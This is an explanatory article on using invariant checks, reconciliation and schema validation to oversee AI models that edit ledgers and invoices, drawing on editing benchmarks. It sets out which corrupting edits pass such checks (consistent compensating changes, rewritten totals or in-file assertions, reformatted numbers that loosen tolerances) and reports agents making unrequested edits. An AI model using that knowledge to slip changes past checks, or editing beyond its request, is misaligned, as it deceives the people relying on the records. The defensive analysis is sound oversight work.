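# Invariant checks as oversight for AI-edited structured documents

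## AI edits to structured documents and the idea of an invariant check

A structured document, such as a ledger, spreadsheet, invoice file, tax filing or database export, has parts with defined types and relations. For example, one field holds a date, another holds an amount, and a total equals the sum of certain lines. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now edit these documents from instructions in ordinary language. A treasurer can ask a model to split a ledger by type of expense, convert the amounts to euros or correct a single payment. The model returns a changed file, which the treasurer may have neither the time nor the skill to read line by line.

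An invariant is a condition that every correct version of a document must satisfy. In a ledger, for example, the total of a column must equal the sum of its amounts. An invariant check is a program that tests such a condition and reports pass or fail. It runs after every edit without a person or AI model interpreting the document, and it always gives the same result for the same file. Bookkeepers and database designers relied on invariants long before language models existed. Their usefulness for overseeing AI editors depends on which errors the models make and how many of those errors break an invariant.

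### A small ledger and its invariants

A small charity keeps the following ledger for March. Its list of accounts is 100 Bank, 400 Donations, 500 Printing and 510 Travel.

| Entry | Date | Description | Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | Donation | 100 | 500.00 | |
| 1 | 3 March | Donation | 400 | | 500.00 |
| 2 | 9 March | Leaflets | 500 | 120.00 | |
| 2 | 9 March | Leaflets | 100 | | 120.00 |
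| 3 | 14 March | Train tickets | 510 | 80.00 | |
| 3 | 14 March | Train tickets | 100 | | 80.00 |
| Total | | | | 700.00 | 700.00 |

Bookkeeping entries have two sides, debit and credit. For a payment, the debit line records what the money was spent on, and the credit line records the account it came from.

Several invariants hold here. Within each entry, the debits equal the credits (double-entry balance). Each figure in the bottom row equals the sum of the column above it. Every account number in the ledger appears in the list of accounts (referential integrity). Every date is a real date, and every amount is a positive number with two decimals. Rules like these usually come from a schema, a formal statement of a document's fields, their types and their allowed values. The figure 700.00 is not an invariant, because the next donation will change it, but it must always agree with the lines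 above it.

An edit is any change that turns one version of the document into the next. Suppose the treasurer writes that the train tickets cost 90.00, not 80.00. The correct edit changes both lines of entry 3 to 90.00 and both totals to 710.00. If a model changes only the debit line, entry 3 has a debit of 90.00 and a credit of 80.00, and the debit total is 10.00 too low. Two checks fail, and either one alone would reveal the mistake.

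### The monitoring loop

Monitoring starts from a saved copy of the last accepted version. The model proposes an edit, either by writing out the whole new file or by listing the cells to change. A program called a parser then reads the result into records such as "entry 3, account 510, debit 90.00". If the parser cannot do this because a column is missing or an amount has become text, the edit fails. Otherwise, the invariant checks run on the records.

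Four things can happen next. If every check passes, the system accepts the edit and saves the new version. It can accept the edit but flag it for a person to review later. It can send the edit back to the model with a description of the failure (for example, entry 3 has debits of 90.00 and credits of 80.00) and wait for a second attempt. Or it can roll back, which means discarding the edit and restoring the saved copy.

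The choice depends mainly on the kind of check. A hard check blocks an edit that fails it, so a failure leads to a return or a rollback. A soft check only flags the edit for attention. Double-entry balance works as a hard check because every correct ledger balances. A check for unusual travel costs works better as a soft one, because a cost ten times the usual amount is probably a misplaced decimal point but could be a legitimate long-haul flight.

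A check can raise a false alarm by failing an edit that was correct. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) documents one in its benchmark, OfficeEditBench, which consists of 170 edits to spreadsheets, slides and text documents. An AI agent had entered an electricity figure exactly as approved, 20.075477 million megawatt-hours. The checker rejected it because someone had rounded the reference value to 20.0755 million, and the check allowed a difference of only about one part in a hundred million. A hard check with that flaw would have blocked correct edits until somebody repaired it.

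A check can also fail in the opposite way, by missing an error. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a check finds. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document operations by AI agents, tested its own verifier on 180 deliberately damaged outputs. The verifier caught 174 of them (96.7%), including every case of a missing or unreadable file. That rate is high, but it was measured on errors the researchers thought to plant, so it may not hold for the errors an AI editor makes.

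If the checks run after every edit, a failure shows which edit caused it and the saved copy is only one edit old, whereas with weekly checks someone has to search through a week of changes. When several people or agents work on one ledger, it may change after a model reads it and before the model writes to it. *RevGuard* (2026), a system of contracts for document editing by language models, deals with this by tying permission to write to a particular version of the file.

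### Valid, authorised and true

A ledger can pass every check and still be wrong, because invariants concern only whether a document is valid, meaning that it breaks none of its rules. A treasurer also cares whether the edit was authorised and whether the result is true. An edit is authorised if it changes what the request covered and leaves everything else alone. The result is true if its figures and classifications match what happened.

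In the earlier train ticket example, the model sets both lines of entry 3 to 90.00 as asked, but while writing out the file it also changes the leaflets from 120.00 to 102.00 on both lines and recalculates the totals to 692.00. The ledger is still valid because every entry balances and every total is correct, but the leaflet change was not authorised. To catch it, a program needs an edit contract, a machine-readable statement of what this one edit may change.

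Now suppose the model makes only the requested correction, but the treasurer misread the receipt, which is for 95.00. The edit is valid and authorised, but the ledger is now false. This is a substantive error, meaning a value or classification that is wrong about the world although the document breaks none of its rules. An unauthorised edit can also make the ledger more accurate, as the unrequested change to the leaflets did if the printer's invoice really was for 102.00.

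One OfficeEditBench task shows the same gap in a realistic file. The approved records give California's electricity total for January as 20,075,477 megawatt-hours, but a workbook has 20,705,477, with two digits swapped. The correction has to reach the workbook, a chart in a slide deck and the conclusions drawn from both. A program can test whether these places agree, but as Wu and Wu point out, agreement is not enough if they all repeat the same wrong value.

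Invariant checks therefore catch unauthorised and false changes only when those changes break an agreement. They catch a digit altered on one line of an entry but miss the same alteration made on both lines. Whether this is a serious weakness depends on what damage models do, which is an empirical question.

### How models damaged documents in DELEGATE-52

The fullest evidence on that question comes from DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Microsoft Research published in April 2026. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes its 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, from accounting and crystallography to recipes and music notation. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), five to ten editing tasks, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the tasks do not need.

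Grading edits in 52 professions would normally require experts in each of them. A round trip, which is an edit followed by its inverse, avoids this. In one accounting environment, the model is asked to split the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into separate files by expense category, and then to merge the files in date order. A perfect editor would end with the original ledger, so any difference is damage. Each step runs in a fresh session, so the model has no memory of the previous step. Ten round trips in a row make 20 interactions.

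For each domain the team wrote a parser and a similarity function that compares two parsed documents and returns a value between 0 and 1. With *s* for the original document and *ŝ* for the document after *k*/2 round trips, the score after *k* interactions is

RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*),

which the results give as a percentage. In recipes, ingredients and steps count for 40% each and tips for 20%. Rewriting 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg costs nothing, and changing it to 800 g costs a good deal. As a test of each function, the researchers removed *K* of a document's *N* blocks and required the score to fall to 1 − *K*/*N* or lower. General-purpose measures did much worse at this job. When GPT-5.4 acted as judge of whether two documents of similar length matched, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the parsed scores.

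The team tested 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI and Moonshot. The table shows the scores for six of them and the share of runs with at least one critical failure, defined as a drop of 10 points or more in a single round trip.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |
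| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |

The three models at the bottom were the study's frontier models. They lost an average of 25% after 20 interactions, compared with 50% across all 19 models. Good early scores did not guarantee good late ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, for example, started level but finished 16 points apart. In the study, a model counted as ready for a domain if it still scored 98 or more at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 domains. Python code was the only domain in which most models (17 of 19) met it.

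In individual runs, models reproduced the document almost perfectly for several rounds and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. These sparse critical failures account for about 80% of the total loss. Better models had them later and less often, and about six in ten of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had none. This is encouraging for a monitoring loop, because rolling back a few identifiable steps would save most of the document, provided that the checks fail at those steps. DELEGATE-52 did not test whether they do, and a document can become less similar to the original without breaking a rule.

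The kind of damage also varied with model strength, with stronger models losing less to deletion and more to corruption as a share of the total. In the 38 domains where counting made sense, Laban and colleagues counted the elements of a document, such as ledger entries, before and after. They classed missing elements as deletion and the rest of the loss as corruption, meaning content that was still present but wrong. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 and scores 0.70, then 0.10 of the loss is deletion and 0.20 is corruption. Deletion made up 70 to 73% of the loss for the weak models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, and 22 to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. In a separate count of labelled failures, the models differed less, with deletion at 28 to 43% of cases, so the size of the shift depends on the method. The shift still makes oversight harder, because the simplest check, a count of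 entries, detects a missing entry but not one whose amount has changed.

Ledgers were among the harder documents. Structured records, the category that includes accounting, averaged 91.5 after a single round trip with GPT-5.2, compared with 97.3 for science and engineering files. Models did better on repetitive, symbol-heavy documents than on prose. They did slightly worse on tasks that required splitting, merging or classifying than on local changes to text.

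GPT-5.4 did much worse on longer documents. In a test of five kinds of document, including ledgers and spreadsheets, each cut to several lengths, its score after 20 interactions was 91.4 at 1,000 tokens and 59.9 at 10,000. Each extra thousand tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. Many business ledgers are far longer than the longest document in this test. Irrelevant files also lowered GPT-5.4's final score, from 77.8 to 71.5.

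Four GPT models did worse when given tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python, by about 6 points on average. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. A model that can run a search-and-replace doesn't need to retype the file, but the models often wrote out whole files themselves. GPT-4.1 used code for 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. The set-up was basic and required only that a model write a file or run some code before finishing. No program tested the file's contents at that point, so the experiment does not show how the models would have done with invariant checks.

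### What the round trips measure

A round-trip score measures how well content survives a series of large, reversible edits, not the quality of any single edit. A model that does only half of the forward task has less to undo, so it may score better. An AI judge classed 16.7% of the sampled steps as only partly carried out. The score also can't show whether an error came from the forward or the backward step.

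Ordinary use is also gentler in some ways. Most requests to a bookkeeper resemble the train ticket correction, which changes four cells, whereas the tasks in DELEGATE-52 reorganise the document. Bookkeepers don't normally split a ledger and merge it again ten times. Variety also mattered. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 finished at 87.1 when it repeated the same round trip ten times, compared with 66.9 when the tasks varied. The 25% figure is therefore not a forecast of how much a charity's books would lose after 20 corrections. On the other hand, real documents are often longer, and a single wrong amount can matter in a set of accounts even if it barely changes a similarity score.

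In May 2026 the team published a clarification, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of task success or user satisfaction. It reports a loss of roughly 19 to 34% for strong models, and below 1% for Python. It adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and domain-specific tools, but doesn't say by how much.

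### Models of late 2026

Newer models have since replaced all the frontier models in that study. Progress was already fast within the study, where the final score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4. The tested versions of the two models are 16 months apart. Other benchmarks suggest that progress has continued. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 75.2% on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), against 52.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in DELEGATE-52. In the part closest to editing, the agent fills in a given workbook and the result is compared cell by cell with an expert's version. Gemini 4 Argon scored 79.6% on that part, against 47.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested whether models could answer professionals' questions about large workbooks, which involves reading rather than editing. Gemini 4 Argon came first,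 with fully correct answers in 38.3% of attempts, and beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 28 points.

OfficeEditBench tests editing directly, with a frozen set of results from September 2026. An edit passes only if it makes every required change and leaves all protected content unchanged. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6 Sol, passed 42 of 50 easy tasks, 44 of 70 medium ones and none of the 50 hard ones, which involve linked changes across a spreadsheet, a slide deck and a text document. It made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks, but in the eight it failed, a hidden worksheet had become visible without anyone asking for it. The two other products in the test also passed no hard task, although all three nearly always delivered files that opened properly. The zeros should be read with some caution, because one failed condition fails the whole task and Wu and Wu had no human reviewers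 confirm the verdicts. Codex still earned about half of the available partial credit on the hard tasks. *WordEval* (2026), which covers eight agent systems editing Word files, reports a similar pattern. Many of the systems still struggle with single operations, and even the strongest scores lower when a task combines several.

Building a workbook from scratch is harder still. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 101 such tasks and required both correct results and professional quality. The best agent passed 16%. Fixed rules could reliably grade only 20 of the 129 criteria, so an AI judge had to grade the other 109. In the Vals AI results, the leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 89% of the checks on formulas but 64% of the checks on numbers when it built workbooks from scratch. A formula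 passes if it refers to the right cells, but it still produces the wrong figure if one of those cells is wrong.

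## Totals and double-entry balance as arithmetic checks

The simplest invariants of a ledger or an invoice are sums, which bookkeepers checked by hand for centuries before computers. Footing means adding up a column to confirm that its stated total is right. For example, an invoice might have lines of 40.00, 25.00 and 10.00 and a total of 75.00. If a model changes 25.00 to 52.00 by swapping the digits and leaves the total alone, the lines add up to 102.00 and the check fails. The gap of 27.00 is also a clue to the cause, because swapping two neighbouring digits always changes an amount by a multiple of 0.09.

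Cross-footing checks totals along both the rows and the columns of a grid. In a budget with a row for each category and a column for each month, the row totals and the column totals must add up to the same grand total. If a single cell is wrong, one row and one column will not match their recorded totals, so cross-footing can detect the error and locate it where they cross.

### Double entry and the accounting equation

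A ledger can also be laid out as a grid, with a row for each entry and a column for each account. The table below shows the charity's March ledger with two later entries added, 60.00 for posters on 21 March and a second donation of 250.00 on 28 March. Debits are positive and credits are negative, as in hledger, a free accounting program that uses plain text files. The charity opened its bank account in March, so every balance starts from zero.

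| Entry | Bank | Donations | Printing | Travel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Donation | +500.00 | −500.00 | | | 0 |
| 2 Leaflets | −120.00 | | +120.00 | | 0 |
| 3 Train tickets | −80.00 | | | +80.00 | 0 |
| 4 Posters | −60.00 | | +60.00 | | 0 |
| 5 Donation | +250.00 | −250.00 | | | 0 |
| Balance | +490.00 | −750.00 | +180.00 | +80.00 | 0 |

Every row adds up to zero, which is what double-entry balance means in this notation. The bottom row gives each account's balance. Bookkeepers call a list of these balances a trial balance, and it must also add up to zero.

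In the accounting equation, an organisation's assets (what it owns) equal its liabilities (what it owes) plus its equity (what remains for its owners or, in a charity, its funds). Income raises equity and expenses reduce it. At the end of March the charity has 490.00 in the bank, no debts, and funds of 490.00 (donations of 750.00 less expenses of 260.00).

The accounting equation follows from double entry. If every row of the grid sums to zero, the account balances also sum to zero, and the equation is a rearrangement of that sum. Testing the equation is therefore redundant when a program calculates the balances from entries that have already passed the zero-sum check. The test is useful for a balance sheet kept as a separate document, because its figures can stop matching the ledger.

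### Which changes escape a set of sums

All of these checks have the same mathematical form. Put the document's *n* numbers in a vector *x*. Each check requires some weighted sum of them to equal a fixed number. The weights of each check make up one row of a matrix *A*, and the fixed numbers make up a vector *b*, so the document passes when

*Ax* = *b*.

For the invoice, *x* is (40, 25, 10, 75), the only row of *A* is (1, 1, 1, −1), and *b* is 0. An edit adds a vector of changes *e*, most of which are usually zero. Since *A*(*x* + *e*) = *b* + *Ae*, the edited document passes exactly when

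*Ae* = 0.

If there are *r* checks and none of them follows from the others, the changes that satisfy this equation form a space of *n* − *r* dimensions. The invoice has four numbers and one check, so there are three independent ways to change it undetected. A model can raise any one of the three lines if it raises the total by the same amount. Every other undetected change is a combination of these. For example, moving 5.00 from the first line to the second leaves the total unchanged.

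Some freedom of this kind is necessary because a correct edit must also satisfy *Ae* = 0, or it would cause a false alarm. With *n* independent checks on *n* numbers, the document would have only one valid version, and every edit would fail. The checks should therefore rule out likely errors while allowing legitimate edits.

If an edit changes only cell *j*, by an amount *δ*, then *Ae* is *δ* times column *j* of the matrix. This is zero only if the whole column is zero, meaning that no check includes the cell. So if at least one check includes a cell, any edit to that cell alone will fail a check, however small the change. A program can list the unprotected cells in advance by looking for columns of zeros.

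Compensating changes go undetected when they cancel out in every check that includes them. Overlapping checks make this harder. Under cross-footing with fixed row and column totals, the smallest undetected change alters four cells at the corners of a rectangle. In the March ledger, a model could record 20.00 of the leaflets as travel and 20.00 of the train tickets as printing. Every entry would still balance, and printing would still total 180.00 and travel 80.00.

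The March grid has 20 cells and five entry checks, which leave 15 undetected directions. A trial balance alone is one check and leaves 19. The extra four are errors that cancel between entries. If the debit for the leaflets is 10.00 too high and the debit for the train tickets is 10.00 too low, the trial balance still adds up to zero, but both entries fail their own checks. Testing every entry takes a program almost no extra time, so there is little reason to test only the totals.

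How likely an error is to escape depends on how models make errors, so it can't be inferred from the number of undetected directions. If models added random noise to cells, the changes would hardly ever cancel exactly. But a model that changes an amount by mistake may also carry the mistake through to the other side of the entry and the totals, as in the earlier leaflet example. Such a consistent error always satisfies *Ae* = 0.

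### Why a check recomputes the total

A check should calculate each total from the lines rather than read it from the file. The five-entry ledger file gives totals of 1,010.00 for both debits and credits. Suppose a model raises one debit from 80.00 to 90.00 and leaves the totals alone. A check that only compares the two stated totals will pass, because its row of the matrix has a zero for every ledger line. Adding up the debits gives 1,020.00, which doesn't match the stated total.

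An Excel file stores each formula with its last calculated result, and a program that changes a cell without recalculating leaves the old result in place. A checker that reads stored results may then test figures from before the edit. Recalculating doesn't help if the formula for the total covers rows 2 to 11 and the model adds a line in row 12, because the new total still omits that line. The checker therefore needs its own rule for which rows to add up.

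Recomputing a total gives limited protection if the model can also rewrite the stated total. A stated total adds one number to *x* and one check to *A*, so *n* − *r* stays the same. The check catches edits that change an entry without updating the total, but it cannot rule out consistent changes to both. Ruling those out requires a figure that the model cannot edit.

### One ledger, six edits

The next table shows six faulty edits, applied one at a time to the train tickets in entry 3. The correct entry debits travel with 80.00 and credits the bank with 80.00.

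| Edit | Entry 3 afterwards | Sum | Double-entry balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One amount altered | Travel +90.00, bank −80.00 | +10.00 | Fails |
| Both amounts altered | Travel +90.00, bank −90.00 | 0 | Passes |
| Wrong account | Printing +80.00, bank −80.00 | 0 | Passes |
| Debit and credit swapped | Travel −80.00, bank +80.00 | 0 | Passes |
| Entry omitted | None | 0 | Passes |
| Entry duplicated | The correct entry, twice | 0 and 0 | Passes |

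Balance catches only the first edit. The other five keep debits equal to credits, and the trial balance passes in the same five cases.

Accounting students learn this as a list of errors that a trial balance does not reveal. AQA's *3.4 Verification of accounting records*, part of an English exam board's syllabus, names six of them:

- Omission: the whole transaction is missing.
- Original entry: the same wrong amount is on both sides. aCOWtancy's *Nature of accounting errors* gives the example of 660 in place of 600.
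- Complete reversal: the debit and credit are the wrong way round.
- Commission: the amount is in the wrong account but the right category, such as rent in the account for repairs.
- Principle: the amount is in the wrong type of account. If the charity buys a computer and records it as maintenance, for example, an asset becomes an expense.
- Compensating errors: two or more mistakes cancel out.

Checking that each entry balances catches compensating errors that a trial balance misses, provided that the mistakes are in different entries. It doesn't catch the other five types of error on the list. The list omits duplicated entries, which go undetected for the same reason as omissions. AQA lists faulty addition, partial omission, transposition and unequal posting as errors that a trial balance reveals. A transposition shows up only if it is on one side, because the same transposition on both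 sides is an error of original entry.

The detection rate depends on how often each kind of error occurs, so one in six is not an estimate of it. In *Evaluating Financial Literacy of Large Language Models through Domain Specific Languages*, Figueroa, Grundmann and colleagues (2025) asked five small open models to write entries for Beancount, a plain-text accounting program similar to hledger. In a sample of 300 outputs, 127 contained an entry that used only existing accounts. Of these, 70 did not balance, 32 balanced but were wrong, and 25 were correct. The balance check therefore caught 70 of the 102 wrong entries, or 69%. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and dated from 2023 and 2024, and many of the errors the check caught were bad arithmetic or wrong signs. Current models probably make fewer such errors, in which case the check would catch a smaller share of the errors they do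 make.

### Adding a bank balance and a count

Suppose the treasurer has two more facts from outside the ledger. The bank statement gives a closing balance of 490.00, and the folder of receipts and donation slips holds five documents. A balance assertion checks that an account has a stated balance on a stated date. A record count checks that the ledger has as many entries as it should. Both fit the general form, though the record count requires each entry to carry a 1 in an extra column that must add up to 5. The next table repeats the six edits with these checks in place.

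| Edit | Textbook name | Balance | Bank (should be 490.00) | Entries (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One amount altered | Unequal posting | Fails | 490.00 | 5 |
| Both amounts altered | Original entry | Passes | 480.00, fails | 5 |
| Wrong account | Commission | Passes | 490.00 | 5 |
| Debit and credit swapped | Complete reversal | Passes | 650.00, fails | 5 |
| Entry omitted | Omission | Passes | 570.00, fails | 4, fails |
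| Entry duplicated | None in the list | Passes | 410.00, fails | 6, fails |

The only error these checks still miss is a posting to the wrong account. In this ledger, the entry count catches nothing that the bank balance check misses, because every entry passes through the bank. If the charity also recorded an unpaid bill from the printer, with a debit to printing and a credit to a supplier's account, a model could delete that entry without changing the bank balance, but the entry count would catch the deletion.

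### Reconciliation to an outside figure

Reconciliation compares a ledger with a record that someone else keeps. The bank calculates 490.00 without looking at the ledger, so a model cannot change that figure by editing the file. In the general form, the bank's figure belongs in *b*, not in *x*.

One assertion reduces the undetected directions in the March grid only from 15 to 14, but it catches four of the six edits, because each of those four changes the amount that one entry takes from or adds to the bank. A model could avoid detection only by offsetting the first change with a second, for example by raising the leaflets to 138.00 and lowering the train tickets to 62.00.

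Matching every line of the bank statement to a line in the ledger rules that out too. This adds five bank checks to the five entry checks and leaves ten directions, all concerning how the other side of each entry is divided among donations, printing and travel. The remaining errors are therefore errors of commission and principle. No outside party keeps a total of what the charity spent on travel, so there is nothing to reconcile that figure against. How often models choose the wrong account is a separate empirical question.

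Accountants also use control accounts, which hold the total owed by all customers or to all suppliers and must equal the sum of the individual balances. Finlay, in *Errors & Journal Entries*, suggests control accounts and bank reconciliations as ways to find errors that a trial balance doesn't reveal. Like other sums, a control account can't detect errors that cancel out. If a model credits a payment to the wrong customer, one balance is too low and another too high, but the total is still right.

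Reconciliation can also cause false alarms, because a bank and a ledger often record the same payment on different days. If the payment for the posters leaves the bank on 2 April, the statement for 31 March shows 550.00, while the ledger correctly shows 490.00. A treasurer would subtract the outstanding 60.00 before comparing the two. A program needs either a list of outstanding items or a separate bank date for each payment, which hledger supports. The list needs checking too, since a model could add a false item to make the figures agree. A genuine item should appear on a later statement.

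### Balance checks in Beancount and hledger

Plain-text accounting programs already run most of these checks. Their files contain entries but no stored account totals, and the program calculates the balances afresh each time it reads the file. In hledger, the train tickets look like this:

```
2026-03-14 Train tickets
    expenses:travel     80.00
    assets:bank        -80.00 = 300.00
```

The two amounts must add up to zero. The figure after the equals sign is a balance assertion that the bank account holds 300.00 after this payment.

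*Balance Assertions in Beancount* (Blais, 2014) describes assertions as the bottom-line figures from account statements, which act as checkpoints. Traditional bookkeeping forbids changes to past entries and corrects mistakes with new ones. Blais, who wrote Beancount, prefers to correct the old entry in place, as long as the known balances still hold. Assertions suit AI editors too, because a model that rewrites a file can also change any past entry.

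The programs differ in ways that affect false alarms. Beancount and hledger test assertions in date order, so rearranging the file is usually safe, although in hledger the order of same-day postings to an account can matter. Ledger, the older program whose format hledger largely follows, tests them in file order. In Blais's example, moving a credit card payment elsewhere in a Ledger file makes an assertion fail, although no date or amount has changed. A Beancount assertion applies at the start of its date, so an assertion of the closing balance for 31 March must be dated 1 April.

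An ordinary balance assertion checks only one currency in one account. If an account should contain only Canadian dollars, an assertion about its Canadian dollars will not reveal a stray amount in US dollars. In hledger, using two equals signs instead of one also checks that the account holds no other currency, and adding an asterisk includes its subaccounts.

hledger also has standing rules that apply throughout the file. For example, `assert none daily type:A balance:<0` requires that no asset account is negative at the end of any day. The program stops with an error at the first rule that fails. Its import command tests the combined file before writing anything and imports nothing if a check fails, so it works as a hard check. It doesn't try to remove duplicates by comparing entries, because two identical bank records can both be genuine (someone may buy two bus tickets at the same price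 on the same day).

A few convenience features weaken the checks when a model writes the file. hledger and Beancount both let the user leave out one amount in an entry, then fill in whatever makes the entry balance. Such an entry cannot fail the balance check, so an overseer should require every amount to be explicit. If the train ticket entry omits both amounts but keeps `= 300.00`, hledger treats that figure as a balance assignment and charges to travel whatever sum brings the bank balance to 300.00. Any mistake in an earlier bank entry then ends up in travel costs, and hledger's manual warns that balance assignments "can hide errors". Beancount's pad directive similarly inserts an entry to make an account match a later assertion, so both features can automate a plug entry.

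Assertions normally sit in the same file as the entries, where a model with write access could change them. hledger also has an option to ignore them. It is safer to keep the outside figures where the model cannot write and have a separate program run the checks. hledger partly supports this, because its check command accepts additional rules that are not in the file.

### Rounding

Sums of amounts already in whole cents can be tested for exact equality, with no tolerance. The program needs exact decimal arithmetic to do this, because in the binary arithmetic that most software uses by default, 0.1 plus 0.2 is not exactly 0.3. Beancount avoids this problem by storing decimals exactly (Blais, 2015, *Beancount Precision & Tolerances*).

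Rounding becomes a problem when amounts come from multiplication or division, as with sales tax, currency conversion or a shared bill. Let *u* be the smallest unit, here 0.01. Rounding to the nearest unit changes an item by at most *u*/2, so the sum of *n* rounded items can differ from the exact total by at most

*τ* = *nu*/2.

If the total is rounded separately, the limit is (*n* + 1)*u*/2. In an example from hledger's manual, three people split a dinner bill of 107.00. Each share rounds to 35.67, so the three add up to 107.01. The difference of 0.01 is within the limit of 0.015. In practice, the third person pays 35.66, which makes the sum exact.

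A tolerance of *τ* can let through an error of up to 2*τ*. If rounding makes the sum too low by *τ*, an error of 2*τ* in the other direction makes it too high by *τ*, and the check still passes. The check catches any larger error. The worst case is unlikely because most rounding differences cancel. If they are independent and evenly spread, their sum has a standard deviation of *u*√(*n*/12). A tolerance of three standard deviations then falsely flags about one correct document in 370 when *n* is large.

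| Rounded items | Worst-case tolerance | Largest error it can let through | Three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 50.00 | 100.00 | 0.87 |

For a long document, the narrower tolerance works well for a soft check and the worst-case limit for a hard check. If the document's rules allow it, defining the total as the sum of the rounded items is better, because the tolerance is then zero.

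Too small a tolerance causes false alarms, as happened with the electricity figure in OfficeEditBench. The reference value was rounded to four decimals, so the agent's figure would have passed with a tolerance of 0.00005, half a unit in the last decimal place.

Beancount infers the tolerance from the number of decimal places in the amounts. For a transaction, it allows half a unit of the last decimal place, or 0.005 for an amount such as 384.61. In Blais's example, a buyer pays 384.61 dollars for 10.22626 fund shares at 37.61 dollars each. The exact product is 384.6096386 dollars, so the difference is less than 0.0004 and the transaction passes. If amounts in one currency have different numbers of decimal places, the amount with the fewest sets the tolerance, ignoring whole numbers. If no tolerance can be inferred, the default is zero.

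Inferring tolerance from a number's decimal places is convenient for people, but it lets an AI editor change the strictness of a check by reformatting a number. Writing 10.7 instead of 10.70 raises the tolerance for the whole transaction from 0.005 to 0.05. Writing 384 instead of 384.00 can have the opposite effect and make a correct purchase fail. Balance assertions are looser and allow a full unit of the last decimal place. An assertion of 4.271 shares accepts anything from 4.270 to 4.272, whereas 4.27 accepts 4.26 to 4.28. Altendorf (2023) reports in *Tolerances and balances* that an assertion of 1.0 still passed after a transfer of 0.1 out of the account. Writing 1.00 would have reduced the tolerance to 0.01. hledger compares balance assertions exactly.

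Small differences can also add up across many entries that each pass the check. At 0.005 per entry, 10,000 entries could be off by a total of 50.00. Before version 1.50, released in September 2025, hledger based its tolerance on the number of decimals shown in reports. According to the changelog in Stackage's *hledger* (2026), this could let remainders accumulate in accounts that nobody reconciles, typically equity, revenues and expenses. Newer versions use the number of decimals in each entry. An option described in hledger's *Release notes* (2026) also records every tolerated difference in a separate account, and Beancount has a similar option. A limit on that account's balance would catch a steady drift in one direction that the entry checks miss.

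## Schema rules and references between records

Arithmetic checks cover only the amounts in a business document. An invoice, for example, also has dates, tax codes, a currency, an invoice number and references to orders and customers. A program called a validator tests these fields against the document's schema.

### The layers of an invoice validator

EN 16931 is the European standard for electronic invoices. It gives each piece of information a number, so BT-1 is always the invoice number and BT-112 the total with value added tax (VAT). It also has a long list of numbered rules. Suppose the charity's printer sent this invoice for the leaflets recorded at 120.00 in the ledger.

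| Field | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | BT-1 | 2026-118 |
| Issue date | BT-2 | 2026-03-09 |
| Currency | BT-5 | EUR |
| Order number | BT-13 | PO-17 |
| Line 1, leaflets, net amount | BT-131 | 80.00 |
| Line 2, delivery, net amount | BT-131 | 20.00 |
| Sum of line net amounts | BT-106 | 100.00 |
| Total without VAT | BT-109 | 100.00 |
| Total VAT | BT-110 | 20.00 |
| Total with VAT | BT-112 | 120.00 |

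Both lines have the VAT code S, for the standard rate. A VAT summary lists that code once, with a rate of 20%, a taxable amount of 100.00 and tax of 20.00.

A validator tests the file in layers, since a program can't add up amounts until it has checked that they are numbers. For each layer, the next table shows an edit that fails the check and a wrong edit that passes it.

| Layer | Edit that fails | Wrong edit that passes |
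|---|---|---|
| Well-formed syntax | The description becomes "Leaflets & flyers" with a bare ampersand | The description becomes "Posters" |
| Types and required fields | The issue date becomes "9 March 2026" | The issue date becomes 2026-03-19 |
| Allowed codes | The currency becomes "Euro" | The currency becomes SEK throughout the file |
| Uniqueness | Both lines get the line number 1 | The invoice number becomes another unused number |
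| References | The delivery line's VAT code becomes Z (zero rate), which the VAT summary lacks | The order number becomes PO-18, another real order |
| Relations between fields | The leaflets line becomes 90.00 and nothing else changes | The leaflets line becomes 90.00 and the model recalculates the unit price, VAT and totals |

These invoices are usually XML files, in which tags mark the start and end of each field. XML reserves the ampersand for special codes, so a bare one makes the file unreadable to a parser. The usual schema language for XML can require an amount to be a decimal number, but it cannot require a total to equal the sum of the lines. The standard's rules therefore use a second language, Schematron, which can compare fields.

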